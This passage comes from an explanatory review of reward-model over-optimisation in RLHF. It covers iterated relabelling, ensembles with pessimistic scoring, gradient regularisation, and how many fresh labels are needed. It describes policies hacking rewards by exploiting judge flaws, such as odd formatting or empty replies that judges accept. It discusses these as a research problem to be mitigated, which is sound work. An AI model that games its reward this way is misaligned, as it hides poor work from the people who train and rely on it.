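The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. It can't hold for very short rounds, because for a fixed d the extra gain would grow without limit as k increased. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail below some minimum distance. The divergence bound that Aouad and colleagues use limits the first-round gain to √2 standard deviations per unit of distance when rewards are normally distributed. With the illustrative values, the formula exceeds that limit when a round covers a distance of less than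 about 0.36.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated relabelling over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models were much smaller, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human judges. In each round the gold model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from one round to the next. For most methods the gains became smaller after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

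The shrinking gains don't match the formula, which predicts the same gain from every round of equal length. But Wolf and colleagues got the most robust results by restarting each round from the original policy, so the distances don't accumulate across rounds. The policy improves because it trains against a better reward model, not because it moves further. When they continued from an already optimised policy, training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation; a policy can keep a bad behaviour after a new reward model stops rewarding it.

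Training the reward model on comparisons from every round also worked far better than using only the latest round's. By the fourth round, this meant four times as much data, which may explain part of the advantage. Fresh labels can't correct the judges' consistent biases.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Making reward models larger reduces over-optimisation but isn't always practical, because developers usually build them from extensively pretrained language models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed training several reward models and combining their scores conservatively. The simplest combination is the average. According to Wolf and colleagues, ensembles brought only limited improvements in that work, so they also tried rewarding the policy with the lowest score from any of the models.

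Taking the lowest score helps when the reward models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating a given bad response. If their mistakes are independent, all five overrate it once in 100,000 cases. If all five have learned the same preference for long answers, they may all overrate it 10% of the time, and taking the lowest score doesn't help.

Even if the five models made independent mistakes, they would all overrate the same 100 or so out of 10 million different bad responses, and training pushes the policy towards those responses. Ensembles should therefore delay the fall in true reward more than they prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise concluded in 2024 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Wolf and colleagues tried several ways of combining the reward models from successive rounds, and some over-optimisation always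 remained.

If a pessimistic score never exceeded the true reward, the policy's average true reward would always be at least its average score. If training raised the average score to 0.8, the average true reward might have fallen from a higher value, but it would still be at least 0.8. It is hard to make the score low enough on responses nobody has judged. Disagreement among reward models reveals only the errors they don't share.

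Giving unfamiliar responses low scores also withholds reward from the good ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that pessimistic verifiers did less damage than optimistic ones for the same selection error, and recommends erring towards pessimism. But the noisy verifiers were pessimistic too, and at noise rates of 15% and above the policy ended worse than it started.

### Avoiding steep rewards

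Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to keep the policy where the reward is more likely to be right. They maximise

J − γ|∇J|²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours flat peaks, where small changes to the policy hardly change the reward.

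Ackermann and colleagues argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the proxy reward. A judge might give a wrong answer a high score because of one odd piece of formatting, and give a slightly different answer a low score. If similar responses have similar true quality, the proxy must be wrong about at least one of the two. A policy on a flat peak rarely writes similar responses with such different scores. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for policies whose outputs are continuous and normally distributed, and for proxies that vary smoothly. Text meets neither condition exactly, and it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two responses.

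In one experiment, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the correct answers. Without the penalty, the gradient grew sharply as the policy began to exploit the judge, and true reward collapsed. With the penalty, true reward did not collapse and ended higher. Across their experiments, the method did better than a KL penalty, including with a learned preference model. They also found that periodically replacing the reference policy in a KL penalty, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, leads the policy to flatter regions where the reward is more accurate.

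The method prevented the fall in these runs, but it may fail if the reward is wrong over a wide, flat region. Ackermann and colleagues say their theory doesn't exclude this case. The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested may have such regions, since they accepted many different empty replies. The assumption about similar responses can also fail, as in arithmetic, where changing one digit makes a right answer wrong.

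Moya and colleagues included gradient regularisation in their artificial tests. In one test, accepted errors kept increasing under gradient regularisation, while projected audit correction reduced them. In another, they followed one regularised run and scored it twice, the second time swapping which accepted responses counted as correct. At the strongest setting, the run achieved selective control less than a quarter of the time under one scoring and never under the other. The regularisation penalty uses no labels, so it can't adapt to which scoring is true. Any protection it gives relies on the assumption that good responses are surrounded by other good ones.

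### How many labels would keep a reward ahead

Collecting fresh labels is the most direct way to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, and Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how many are needed. Without a KL penalty, the policy's distance from its starting point grows roughly in proportion to training steps. If true reward peaks after 1,000 steps with each reward model, a 10,000-step run needs at least ten reward models. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 comparisons per reward model in their main experiments, so ten would require 900,000.

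Smaller batches save fewer comparisons than their size suggests. A useful reward model needs at least about 2,000 comparisons, so ten rounds could use as few as 20,000. But a reward model trained on so few would probably have a larger β and fail sooner. If β were 0.8 instead of 0.4, each round would peak after about 290 steps, and the same run would need 35 rounds and 70,000 comparisons. Nobody has measured β well enough at different dataset sizes to find the schedule that needs the fewest comparisons.

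Comparisons collected during training are more useful than labels collected at the start because they cover responses that the policy has started to write. Under Aouad and colleagues' bound, even ten times as many labels at the start would justify little extra divergence.

Stronger policies probably need more rounds of labelling. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with a reasoning judge, larger policies peaked sooner. If every later round peaked as quickly as the first, 10,000 steps would take about 31 rounds of labelling for the 4-billion-parameter policy and 77 for the 8-billion-parameter one.
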